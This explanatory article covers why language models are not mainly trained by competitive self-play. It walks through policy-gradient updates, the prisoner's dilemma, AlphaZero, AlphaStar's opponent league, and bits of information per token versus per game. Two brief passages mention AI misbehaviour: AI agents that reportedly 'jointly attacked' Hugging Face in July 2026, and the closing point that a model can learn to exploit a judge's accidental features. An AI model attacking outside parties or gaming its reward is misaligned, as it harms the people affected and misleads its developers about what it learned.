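# Why large language models are not mainly trained by game-theoretic self-play, and how they are trained instead

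## What training on games would mean, and what is true of language models today

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first train the models to predict existing text, then adjust them using examples, people's judgements of their answers, and rewards for tasks whose results a program can check. Self-play is a different training method, in which a neural network plays a game against current or past copies of itself and learns from the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go through self-play, without human games to imitate.

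Given that success, one might ask why developers do not train language models in the same way, on competitive games or on the problems of trust and bargaining that game theorists study. The answer depends largely on the kind of game, and on how much a model can learn from the result of a game compared with a page of text. The premise that developers do not train models this way is also less certain than it was, since OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents.

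### How a policy learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they led to higher reward. It trains a policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. The actions are legal moves in Go and tokens in a language model. A language model's policy is the network itself, whose parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine how likely each token is given the preceding text. The model makes one complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a scoring procedure turns the outcome into a number, the reward.

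The training program then compares that reward with what it expected. The difference is the advantage. Suppose a model answers the same arithmetic question four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong attempt has one of −0.25. Next comes the gradient, which gives for every parameter the direction and rate at which a small change would make the chosen action more likely. For a single action, the update is:

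change in parameters = step size × advantage × gradient of log(probability of the chosen action)

A minimal example has two actions and one parameter θ, with the probability of the first action equal to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, each action has a 50% chance. Suppose the policy picks the first action, the advantage is 2, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5, so θ rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of the first action rises from 50% to about 52.5%. A negative advantage would have lowered it below 50%. Training a language model means doing this for billions of parameters over a great many attempts.

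In the simplest version, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, including the useless ones. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* is about rebuilding AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero. According to its notes, plain reinforcement learning on a language model has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens produced the right answer, while AlphaGo's search proposes a better action at every move.

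### How developers make a current language model

Language models are first pretrained on a very large body of text. At each position, the update makes the token that actually came next more likely, and there is no reward. All later training is called post-training, and *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods for it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate chosen examples of good answers. Preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's comparisons of answers to move the model towards the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program or a known answer to check the result, as with a maths problem or a piece of code. The mix of methods has changed quickly. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT first by imitation, then fitted a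 reward model to human comparisons, and then applied reinforcement learning against that reward model. Large-scale reinforcement learning became central with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

Which kind of training is the "main" one therefore depends on the measure. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67% of the total at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The figures come from outside the companies, and those for the later quarters are projections. But if they are even roughly right, the choice of reward matters far more than it did two years earlier, and reinforcement learning is the stage where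 games could most easily be used.

### Kinds of game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player chooses a strategy and the combination of choices determines every player's payoff. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess is the usual example. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, so they benefit from helping each other. Two people trying to meet in a crowded station without a phone are playing a common-payoff game. In a general-sum game, the total payoff is not fixed, so the players may gain or lose together. Common-payoff games are general-sum games, but most general-sum games mix shared and opposed interests.

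The mixed cases include social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the AI industry. Many automated crawlers were competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites, and their combined traffic knocked some of the sites offline, which none of the crawlers' operators wanted.

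The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting, whatever B does. By defecting, A gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so two players who each reason correctly about their own payoff get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

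Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players cooperate, either could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting. If only one defects, the other could go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both defect, a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch, even though their combined total of 2 is the lowest in the table. An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily good for any player. It can also involve random choices. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each option at random a third of the time.

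Repeating the game can make cooperation score higher than defection. Suppose A and B play ten rounds, and B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying A's previous move. If A always defects, A scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. If A always cooperates, A scores 30. But if B always cooperates, A can score 50 by always defecting. The best policy depends on the partner, which makes it hard to say what a training program should count as playing well. This is easier in two-player zero-sum games, where some strategy gives the best guaranteed result against any opponent. Piche and colleagues note that such a worst-case guarantee is not straightforward even to define in general-sum games, and they instead test their models against greedy and learning opponents.

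### Four meanings of "trained on games"

The phrase covers several practices that have little in common, and the experiments of Piche and colleagues happen to illustrate them all.

A language model's pretraining text probably contains textbook chapters on the prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues thought this likely enough that they disguised the game by removing its name and relabelling the two choices A and B. The model learns from such text how people write about the game and what they tend to recommend, but it receives no payoff for playing well.

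Researchers may also test a model on games, which measures what it can already do without changing its parameters. Piche and colleagues told a model to follow tit-for-tat-like strategies, with no further training. It did so in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but did not achieve robust cooperation in two games about dividing goods.

Training on a game means using the payoff as the reward, so that the result of the game changes the model's policy. The opponent can still be a fixed program. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned by playing against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose parameters were frozen. After roughly 50 training steps, the Qwen model had begun to exploit the larger model. Because the opponent never changes, this kind of training is close to ordinary reinforcement learning on a task.

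In self-play, a policy plays against itself or an earlier copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The opponent is about the right strength at every stage, but it also keeps changing. A policy can become good at beating its latest version and forget how to play against older ones. To counter this, Piche and colleagues stored earlier versions and drew the opponent from them in some of the games.

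Only self-play and rewards for game results are relevant to why language models learn as they do. Nobody disputes that the models' training text includes writing about chess, or that researchers test the models on it.

"Self-play" is also used more loosely, so a headline about self-play for language models may concern something quite unlike chess. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) starts two models from random parameters. One generates small computer programs, and the other learns to predict the bytes those programs produce. The generator is rewarded for sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict, so the curriculum gets harder as the learner improves. Neither model trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions of natural data improve steadily as computation increases. Levine presents this as an initial proof of concept. The generator is in a sense an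 adaptive opponent, as in self-play, but it does not win when the learner fails, because a sequence far beyond the learner's ability helps neither model.

### What is publicly known, and how far it can be trusted

A limited search of public sources found no report of a leading language model whose main training signal comes from competitive self-play or a social dilemma. Research groups do train smaller models this way. Piche and colleagues ran self-play on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, adjusting only a small set of added parameters in each, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning drove them towards selfish play. The researchers also write that developers train modern agentic systems from a single-agent perspective, treating other agents as a fixed part of the surroundings.

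That description no longer fits every leading laboratory. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy, has said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. In this multi-agent training the models work with teammates, whereas AlphaZero played against an opponent. If the agents share the reward, the training most closely resembles a common-payoff game.

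The negative finding is weaker than it may sound, because laboratories do not publish their full training methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model of that September, spends about one of its more than seventy pages on data and training. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Elsewhere OpenAI writes that its alignment improvements ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. These descriptions fit a reinforcement learning stage full of multiplayer games as well as they fit one with none. The summary of training content that OpenAI prepared under the EU's AI Act gives kinds of data, broad size bands (over a million hours of video, for instance) and the latest date of collection, 6 August 2026.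 Even a complete list of the data would not show what the model was rewarded for.

Outsiders also can't easily fill the gap by experiment. Lambert, who has spent several years building post-training recipes in the open, says that the published literature has many gaps around ideas that will matter later, and that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach without very large resources.

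Still, secrecy weakens some versions of the claim more than others. The claim that self-play is not the *main* training signal has reasonable support. The recipes Lambert traces from 2022 to 2026, several of them from developers who release their models, all rest on imitation, preferences and checkable tasks. A laboratory that had put competitive games at the centre would have departed from all of these recipes without anyone outside noticing. The claim that leading laboratories make *no* use of competitive games has hardly any support, because a laboratory's silence is weak evidence. Brown, for example, discussed team training in interviews after OpenAI's agents had jointly attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. He called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train" and attributed the eventual success mainly to more general and powerful models, but, as Understanding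 AI points out, he did not say what else had changed. A laboratory could similarly be using competitive games as one ingredient among many without disclosing it, so outsiders can say only that such use is "not publicly reported".

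## How self-play works in two-player zero-sum games

Competitive games were a good training signal for AlphaZero because learning to beat a copy of itself in two-player zero-sum games also prepared it for other opponents, and because it could play millions of games an hour. Whether competitive games would be a good training signal for language models depends partly on whether the same conditions hold for them.

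### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero grew out of two earlier DeepMind programs. AlphaGo first learned from databases of human Go games, while AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play (*Learning to Play*, 2026). AlphaZero used a more general version of the self-play method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop in which a neural network suggests moves, a search improves on them, and the network learns to suggest what the search found.

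The network takes a board position s and outputs p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, an estimate of the final result from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Its parameters start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores some of the ways the game could continue. In training, each search consisted of 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves that have a high probability from the network, have led to good positions in earlier simulations, or have been tried only a few times. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there, and the program uses that estimate to update the average for each move that led there. The share of simulations that went through each available move gives a new list of probabilities,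 π. This is usually a better guide to strong moves than p, because the search takes into account how the opponent could reply. The program draws its move from π, then runs a new search to choose the other side's move.

When the game ends, the rules give a result z of 1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss, added up over positions from many games:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

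The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the search's. The third penalizes large parameters, and the constant c sets the strength of that penalty.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The 800 simulations split 160, 560 and 80 among them, so π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The second term is then about 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if p matched π. If the network estimates v = 0.1 and the player wins, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The update therefore makes the second move more likely and raises the value estimate.

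The result of the game affects the move probabilities p only indirectly. It trains v, a better v improves later searches, and those searches provide better targets for p. If a player blunders but still wins, the blunder gets a low target as long as the search rated it poorly, whereas the simplest form of reinforcement learning would make it more likely, along with every other move the winner made. Each position provides a target for p from its own search and a target for v from the final result.

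Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and then played matches of 100 games against strong existing programs.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Search time per move in training | 40 milliseconds | 80 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds |
| Match opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training |
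| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine, after about four hours of training. Much of this speed came from the hardware, with 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips generating the games and 64 newer ones training the network. In chess, the system completed roughly 1,400 games per second.

### What minimax play guarantees

AlphaZero beat Stockfish without ever having trained against it. Game theory gives a reason to expect that kind of transfer in two-player zero-sum games. Let x be the strategy of player A, y the strategy of player B, and U(x, y) the average payoff to A, so that B receives −U(x, y). John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, if players may randomise,

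max over x of min over y of U(x, y) = min over y of max over x of U(x, y)

On the left, A chooses a strategy first and B replies with the one that hurts A most. On the right, B chooses first. The two sides are equal, so a player who chooses well loses nothing by choosing first. Their shared value is called the value of the game, and a strategy that guarantees it against every opponent is a minimax strategy. In these games, the minimax strategies are also the Nash equilibrium strategies. So if a policy reaches equilibrium against a copy of itself, no other opponent can do better against it than the copy does.

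In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability averages 0 whatever the opponent does, because wins, ties and losses are equally likely. An opponent can exploit any other mixture. For example, against someone who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round.

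But the equal mixture still earns only 0 against the opponent who favors rock. A minimax strategy protects against the worst case, but it may win much less than it could against a weak opponent. Noam Brown discussed this trade-off in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He explained that in two-player poker, minimax play cannot lose on average and usually wins because opponents make mistakes. A human expert who adapts to a poor player can win much more, but becomes exploitable in turn. Brown said that the poker programs of the mid-2010s needed about 10,000 hands to profile an opponent, while a good human needed about a dozen.

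*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play. It trains against past versions of itself and against policies that the designers wrote by hand with deliberate flaws, such as being too aggressive. AlphaZero, by contrast, was given only the rules. Designers who want an agent to do well against a particular population of players have to supply some information about that population.

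The guarantee also applies to the average result from playing both sides. If moving first is an advantage, a minimax player may lose when moving second, but will at least break even on average over a match in which the players take turns to start. Minimax play is less appealing when there are more than two players, or when players can gain by cooperating. Brown said he learned this with Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game.

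### Why the latest policy can go round in circles

Self-play can fail to find a minimax strategy even when one exists. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by always switching to the best reply to its latest version. It starts with rock, then moves to paper, scissors, and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the program never gets harder to beat.

Smaller steps do not solve the problem. If a policy plays rock slightly more often than paper or scissors, paper has a positive advantage, so reinforcement learning makes paper more likely. Once the policy plays paper most often, scissors becomes the better move, and so on.

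In fictitious play, a method from the early 1950s, a program responds to the whole record of past play instead of to its latest version. In the table below, the program starts with rock and then always picks the move that would have scored highest against all its moves so far. If two moves tie, it picks the one it did not just play.

| Round | Record so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Total score against that record (rock, paper, scissors) | Move chosen |
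|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | none | rock |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | paper |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | paper |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | scissors |
| 5 | 1, 2, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | scissors |
| 6 | 1, 2, 2 | 0, −1, 1 | scissors |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, −2, 1 | rock |

From round 7 on, the program repeatedly plays three rocks, three papers and three scissors. After 96 rounds it has played the three moves 31, 32 and 33 times, and each move's share keeps getting closer to a third. Only the average is close to minimax play, because the program's next move is still entirely predictable.

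The simple cycle of rock, paper, scissors also averages a third each, but only because the payoffs are symmetrical. If rock's win over scissors counted double, the equilibrium would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Fictitious play's average would move to this new equilibrium, while the simple cycle would still average a third each because the best replies would not change.

No-regret methods reach the same result with a different rule. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single move in every round. If it played rock and lost to paper, it would have scored 1 more with paper and 2 more with scissors. A player using regret matching, one such method, then plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, and updates its regret for each move after every round. Over time the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

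When both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to minimax play. Suppose A has earned u per round on average, and each player's average regret is at most ε. A's regret bound means that no move could have earned more than u + ε against B's average strategy, so the value of the game, which is the most A can guarantee, is at most u + ε. B's regret bound means that A's average strategy earns at least u − ε against anything B plays. A's average strategy therefore guarantees a payoff within 2ε of the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors with ε at 0.01, it would lose at most 0.02 per round on average to any opponent.

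In two-player zero-sum games, certain self-play methods, such as fictitious play and no-regret learning, are guaranteed to converge to the minimax policy. In their standard forms, the guarantee covers the average of all the policies produced during training, so it does not apply if a developer keeps only the newest network. The proofs also assume that each reply or update is computed exactly, while a neural network only approximates it. Brown told Latent Space that programs that play each other and learn from their mistakes are "guaranteed" to converge to the minimax policy, which is too strong a claim about self-play in general.

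AlphaZero kept only the newest network and used its latest parameters to play both sides. This is less risky in chess and Go than in rock-paper-scissors because both players see the whole board. Every position has a best move that stays best even if the opponent expects it, so a good policy doesn't need to randomise. AlphaZero was superhuman at Go, but it had not reached minimax play. The Go match allowed no draws, so one colour must always win with perfect play. A minimax player would never lose with that colour, but AlphaZero lost 19 games as White and 21 as Black.

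### AlphaStar's pool of opponents

Cycling became a practical problem in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and command them in real time while seeing only part of the map. Its units counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, who built DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, write in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that self-play as used in chess and Go learns quickly but may cycle indefinitely. In a simplified test, plain self-play produced agents that had high ratings but were more likely to forget how to beat their own past versions.

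Fictitious self-play adapts the remedy from rock-paper-scissors to neural networks. Averaging two networks' parameters does not average their behaviour, so the program keeps a pool of old versions and draws one as the opponent for each game. DeepMind's own account, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that even this did not produce strong agents in StarCraft. The researchers therefore changed how they chose opponents from the pool and the purpose those opponents served.

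The main agents, the ones meant to become good at the game, played each stored opponent in proportion to how often that opponent beat them. If three opponents beat an agent in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, the agent would play them in those proportions, and so spend little time on opponents it usually beat. It also played a fixed share of its games against current main agents, to keep the fast learning of ordinary self-play.

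The researchers also trained exploiters. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for flaws in them, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole pool. An exploiter did not have to be a good all-round player, because one simple attack that worked was enough to make the main agent learn a defence. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main agents never restarted, but a main exploiter restarted each time a copy of it joined the pool, so that it would search for new flaws.

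The league had 3 main agents, one for each of the game's races, and 9 exploiters. Each trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, and together they produced almost 900 stored players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues also checked for cycling by calculating an equilibrium among all the players in the league at each point in time. Older players had little weight in it, which suggests that the newer ones had improved. The online matches are weaker evidence about exploitability, because human opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar and could not study it over repeated games.

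This remedy takes a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an independent reimplementation, found that a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days with as many steps as AlphaStar used. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent. Playing against past versions did let the agent consistently surpass them.

AlphaStar also relied on human play throughout training. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, which alone put it above 84% of players. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty then helped keep its action probabilities close to those of the imitation-trained policy. DeepMind wrote that without prior knowledge an agent would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies, since it has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and makes thousands of choices before it learns who won. AlphaStar is a closer precedent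 for language models than AlphaZero is, because it learned to imitate people first and then improved through reinforcement learning.

### Brown's comparison of AlphaGo with language models

Brown compared the two histories in the June 2025 interview, and again in a lecture at Berkeley that October. An attendee's unfinished notes on the lecture, *Lecture 06* (2025), set out the comparison as a table, which amounts to this:

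| Step | AlphaGo | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from human data | Human Go games | Large amounts of internet text |
| Use more computation when choosing an answer | Monte Carlo tree search | Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers |
| Improve through self-play | Games against itself | "don't have that piece yet" |

Human data made AlphaGo strong, search made it stronger, and self-play took it far beyond human players. Brown told Latent Space that Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where self-play leads towards a policy one actually wants. Outside such games, he said, somebody has to decide what the models should optimise, which is much harder. In mathematics, for example, a model could set its copy problems that are difficult but pointless. He was responding to the view, which he said many people hold, that self-play is the next and maybe last step to superintelligence.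 In a lecture, he said people's intuition about self-play is "basically overfit" to games like Go and chess.

Brown was leading OpenAI's multi-agent team in 2025, so he had little reason to understate the value of self-play. He declined to describe the team's work to the interviewers. Readers can check his argument about zero-sum games without knowing OpenAI's methods, but the remark about the missing piece is one insider's summary from October 2025. OpenAI's team training does not supply that piece because it involves teammates rather than opponents.

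The comparison is looser than the rows suggest. In AlphaZero, search and self-play are part of the same loop, because search provides the training targets. AlphaZero also used no human data. It could do without because the rules of Go determine which moves are good, regardless of how people play. English has no comparable rules that determine what a sentence means, so a language model could not learn English just by starting from random parameters and playing against itself.

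### The conditions that made self-play work

AlphaZero's games had two players with exactly opposed interests, which makes minimax play possible to define and worth having. Several other conditions also mattered.

- The rules were fixed and complete. Silver and colleagues could list all the legal chess moves within a set of 4,672 possible outputs. A position had the same legal moves and the same meaning on the last day of training as on the first.
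- A program could simulate the game exactly and cheaply. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules and used it during search to work out the position after each imagined move. If an average chess game lasted 100 moves, counting both sides, then 44 million games at 800 simulations per move would have taken about 3.5 trillion simulations. No person had to take part in any of them.
- Nobody could dispute who had won. The rules turned the final position into a result, with no judge to persuade or mislead. The researchers did have to make one choice of their own, which was to score chess and shogi games that ran on too long as draws.
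- Winning was the skill the developers wanted. A chess program that beats everyone is a good chess program. In poker this already starts to slip, since a player may care more about the size of the winnings than about never losing on average. With a language model that gives medical advice or drafts a contract, the person on the other side is usually not an opponent at all.

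## Next-token prediction, and how much it teaches compared with a game result

AlphaZero could learn Go from the rules instead of human examples, but English has no rules that could replace such examples, so developers start by training a language model to predict existing text, one token at a time. This gives the model far more information per token than a game result does. It also teaches the model to write sentences, which it must do before it can earn any reward in a game played in words.

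### One prediction, step by step

The training program splits a passage into tokens. At each position, the network reads the tokens so far and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which has on the order of 100,000 entries. A function called softmax turns the scores s into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over all tokens j)

The program then looks up the token that actually came next and calculates the loss:

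loss = −log₂(probability of the actual next token)

This number is the surprisal of the actual token, in bits. If the model gave that token a probability of 1, the surprisal is 0 bits; a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/4 gives 2 bits. Pretraining consists of lowering the average surprisal over a text, which is called the cross-entropy.

Suppose the text so far is "The knight attacks the king and the", the next word is "queen", and the vocabulary has only four words.

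| Word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 25% | +0.75 | 50% |
| rook | 50% | −0.5 | 29% |
| bishop | 12.5% | −0.125 | 10.5% |
| pawn | 12.5% | −0.125 | 10.5% |

The update raises the actual word's score by 1 minus its probability and lowers each other word's score by that other word's probability. This is a gradient step with a step size of 1, with the loss measured in natural logarithms. The loss falls from 2 bits to just under 1. In a real model, the changes are much smaller and are made to the parameters that produce the scores, so the update also affects predictions in other passages about chess.

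The program makes these predictions at every position in parallel. A passage of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 corrections, and nobody has to label anything because the text already contains the answers.

### What a model can learn about strategy from text

In many of the texts, people want something from each other. Sellers haggle, lawyers argue, and chess players explain their moves. In one transcript, a buyer might offer 400 three times, mention a train to catch, and then go up to 430. A model that has learned how deadlines affect bargaining will give more probability to the seller holding out, and its loss will be lower if the seller does. Similarly, a model can more easily predict a strong player's next move in a recorded chess game if it can keep track of the board.

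The loss depends only on what the person in the text did. If a seller in a negotiation gave in too early, the update makes the model more likely to predict giving in. Pretraining can therefore produce a model that predicts both good and bad negotiators well but has no particular tendency to negotiate well itself.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that next-token prediction both fills a network with knowledge and produces general procedures. One such procedure is picking up a pattern from the text in front of it without any change to its parameters. His example was a network that reads pairs of numbers lying on a line and then completes a new pair. A model with this ability could also adjust to an opponent's habits during a game. Karpathy suspects that models rely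 too much on their knowledge and so do badly when a task takes them away from what people have written on the internet. This is a limitation for strategy, where AlphaZero's best play went beyond anything in the human record.

### How many bits a game provides

If a player wins with probability p, the result of the game provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A win-or-loss result provides at most 1 bit on average, when the player wins half its games. If the player wins 90% of games, it provides 0.47 bits, and at 99% it provides 0.08. Self-play helps keep this number high because a copy of the policy is an evenly matched opponent. Allowing draws raises the maximum only to about 1.6 bits. A thousand tokens of text with an average surprise of 2 bits per token provide 2,000 bits, about 2,000 times as much as the result of a game with a transcript of the same length.

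The gap is largest at the start of training. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Eric Jang uses the prompt "The sky is". Pretraining shows the model that the next word is "blue", whereas a model trained only on reward has to guess a word and learns only whether the guess was right. If 100,000 tokens are equally likely, seeing the answer provides 16.6 bits of information, while checking one guess provides about 0.0002 bits on average. In the four-word chess example, the figures are 1.75 and 0.84 bits, so the gap is much smaller once the model has narrowed down the options.

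John Schulman made the argument more formally in *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. The update is made up of a gradient and an advantage. The gradient depends only on what the model wrote before receiving any reward, so any information about the reward must come from the advantage. If the advantage can take only two values, it carries at most 1 bit, even if the update changes billions of parameters.

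By this count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from very little information. Its training had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, and so at most about 5.3 million bits.

If reinforcement learning provides so few bits, a model should need few adjustable parameters to store them. Thinking Machines tested this by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. In some runs, the researchers froze the original parameters and trained only an add-on with 3 million parameters. The model learned as well in these runs as when they adjusted all its parameters. In supervised training, small add-ons fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity. These results fit the theory but don't establish the figure of one bit per attempt, since 3 million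 parameters could have stored several times as much information.

The figure for pretraining is also uncertain. Thinking Machines puts the typical loss at about 1 bit per token, while *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses about 3. More importantly, the surprise in a text is an upper limit on what a model can learn from it, and the network does not retain most of that information. Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold 140 billion bits. Patel mentioned a Llama 3 model of that size trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it could retain less than a hundredth of a bit per token. Still, 140 billion bits is about 26,000 times the maximum for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The ratio is rough because the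 two models differ, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference.

### Why AlphaZero did better than one bit per game

AlphaZero would have learned slowly if it had relied on wins and losses alone. Karpathy told Patel that learning from a single reward at the end is like "sucking supervision through a straw". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang gives the example of two evenly matched policies that play 100 games of 300 moves each, with one winning 51 to 49. Suppose 50 of its wins were luck and the other came from a single good move it would not normally have made. A program that imitates the winner then has one useful example among about 30,000 moves. Over millions of games the useful moves would eventually stand out, but most of the computation would go to learning from noise.

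AlphaZero avoided this by learning from the move probabilities its search produced. Jang points out that a full set of probabilities carries more information than a single recommended move, because it also shows how good the alternatives were. Most of what AlphaZero learned from each game came from the game's rules and a lot of computation.

Language models have no equally good substitute for this search. In Go, there are at most 361 places to put a stone, so the search can try the same move many times and average the results. A language model choosing between whole steps of reasoning will probably never produce the same step twice, so counting visits is of little use. A half-finished argument is also harder to evaluate than a half-finished game of Go. Jang does not rule out that some form of search will eventually work for language models, but he thinks it suits mathematics better than business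 negotiation, because a mathematician can back up and try another branch. Training models on negotiation games the way AlphaZero learned Go therefore looks less promising.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning works on language models, although counting bits would suggest that it hardly does. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in another 2025 interview that it had "finally worked", though conclusive results were then basically limited to competitive programming and maths. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog essay, starts from the same puzzle. Its author had first accepted the argument from bits, but reinforcement learning often produces large gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining could not do.

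The essay's explanation is that some bits help with a task more than others. Most of the surprise in a text concerns details that don't matter for solving a problem, such as which of two synonyms the writer picked, while a reward depends only on success. A reward also applies to the model's own attempts, and so to mistakes it actually makes, whereas a textbook may correct mistakes the model would never have made. As evidence, the essay claims that reinforcement learning works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token, even though this imitation provides as many bits per token as pretraining does. If so, the number of bits cannot be what matters most, but the essay gives no experiment of its own to support the claim.

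If a pretrained model uses a good method in one attempt out of eight, singling out that method takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Ten training steps of the size used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero contain 5,120 attempts, which is plenty of evidence for that choice even if most of it is noisy. The same reasoning leads to the essay's limit, that reinforcement learning can make a change that needs few bits but cannot teach a model language from scratch.

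This reply supports training on maths better than training on games, because it assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants. The developer of a maths model usually wants correct proofs, so a bit about correctness is valuable. A bit about who won a round of poker is just as relevant to skill at poker, but a developer who wants a better general assistant would need some reason to think that this skill will carry over to other tasks. The essay itself expects reinforcement learning to improve the rewarded task a great deal and to leave other tasks unchanged or slightly worse.

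### The cold start

The difficulty of getting a first reward is called the cold start. Suppose a randomly initialised language model has to write a ten-token message that makes sense in a negotiation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages. Even if 10²⁰ of them were acceptable, a random message would have a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being one. At a billion messages per second, the model would need about 2,000 times the age of the universe to expect one success. Narrowing the possible messages to the acceptable ones would take only about 100 bits of information, but the model cannot receive those bits because all its attempts fail. If every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as Thinking Machines notes, the policy learns nothing.

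Silver and colleagues could start AlphaZero from random play because the program only had to choose among legal moves. Even when two players place Go stones at random, one of them wins. Jang thinks the method is elegant mainly because the program never has to improve from a success rate of zero.

Making a language game competitive does not solve the problem. If a judge had to pick a winner between two streams of random tokens, every round would produce a reward. But the reward would depend on whatever accidental features swayed the judge, and a model can learn to exploit those without getting any closer to English.

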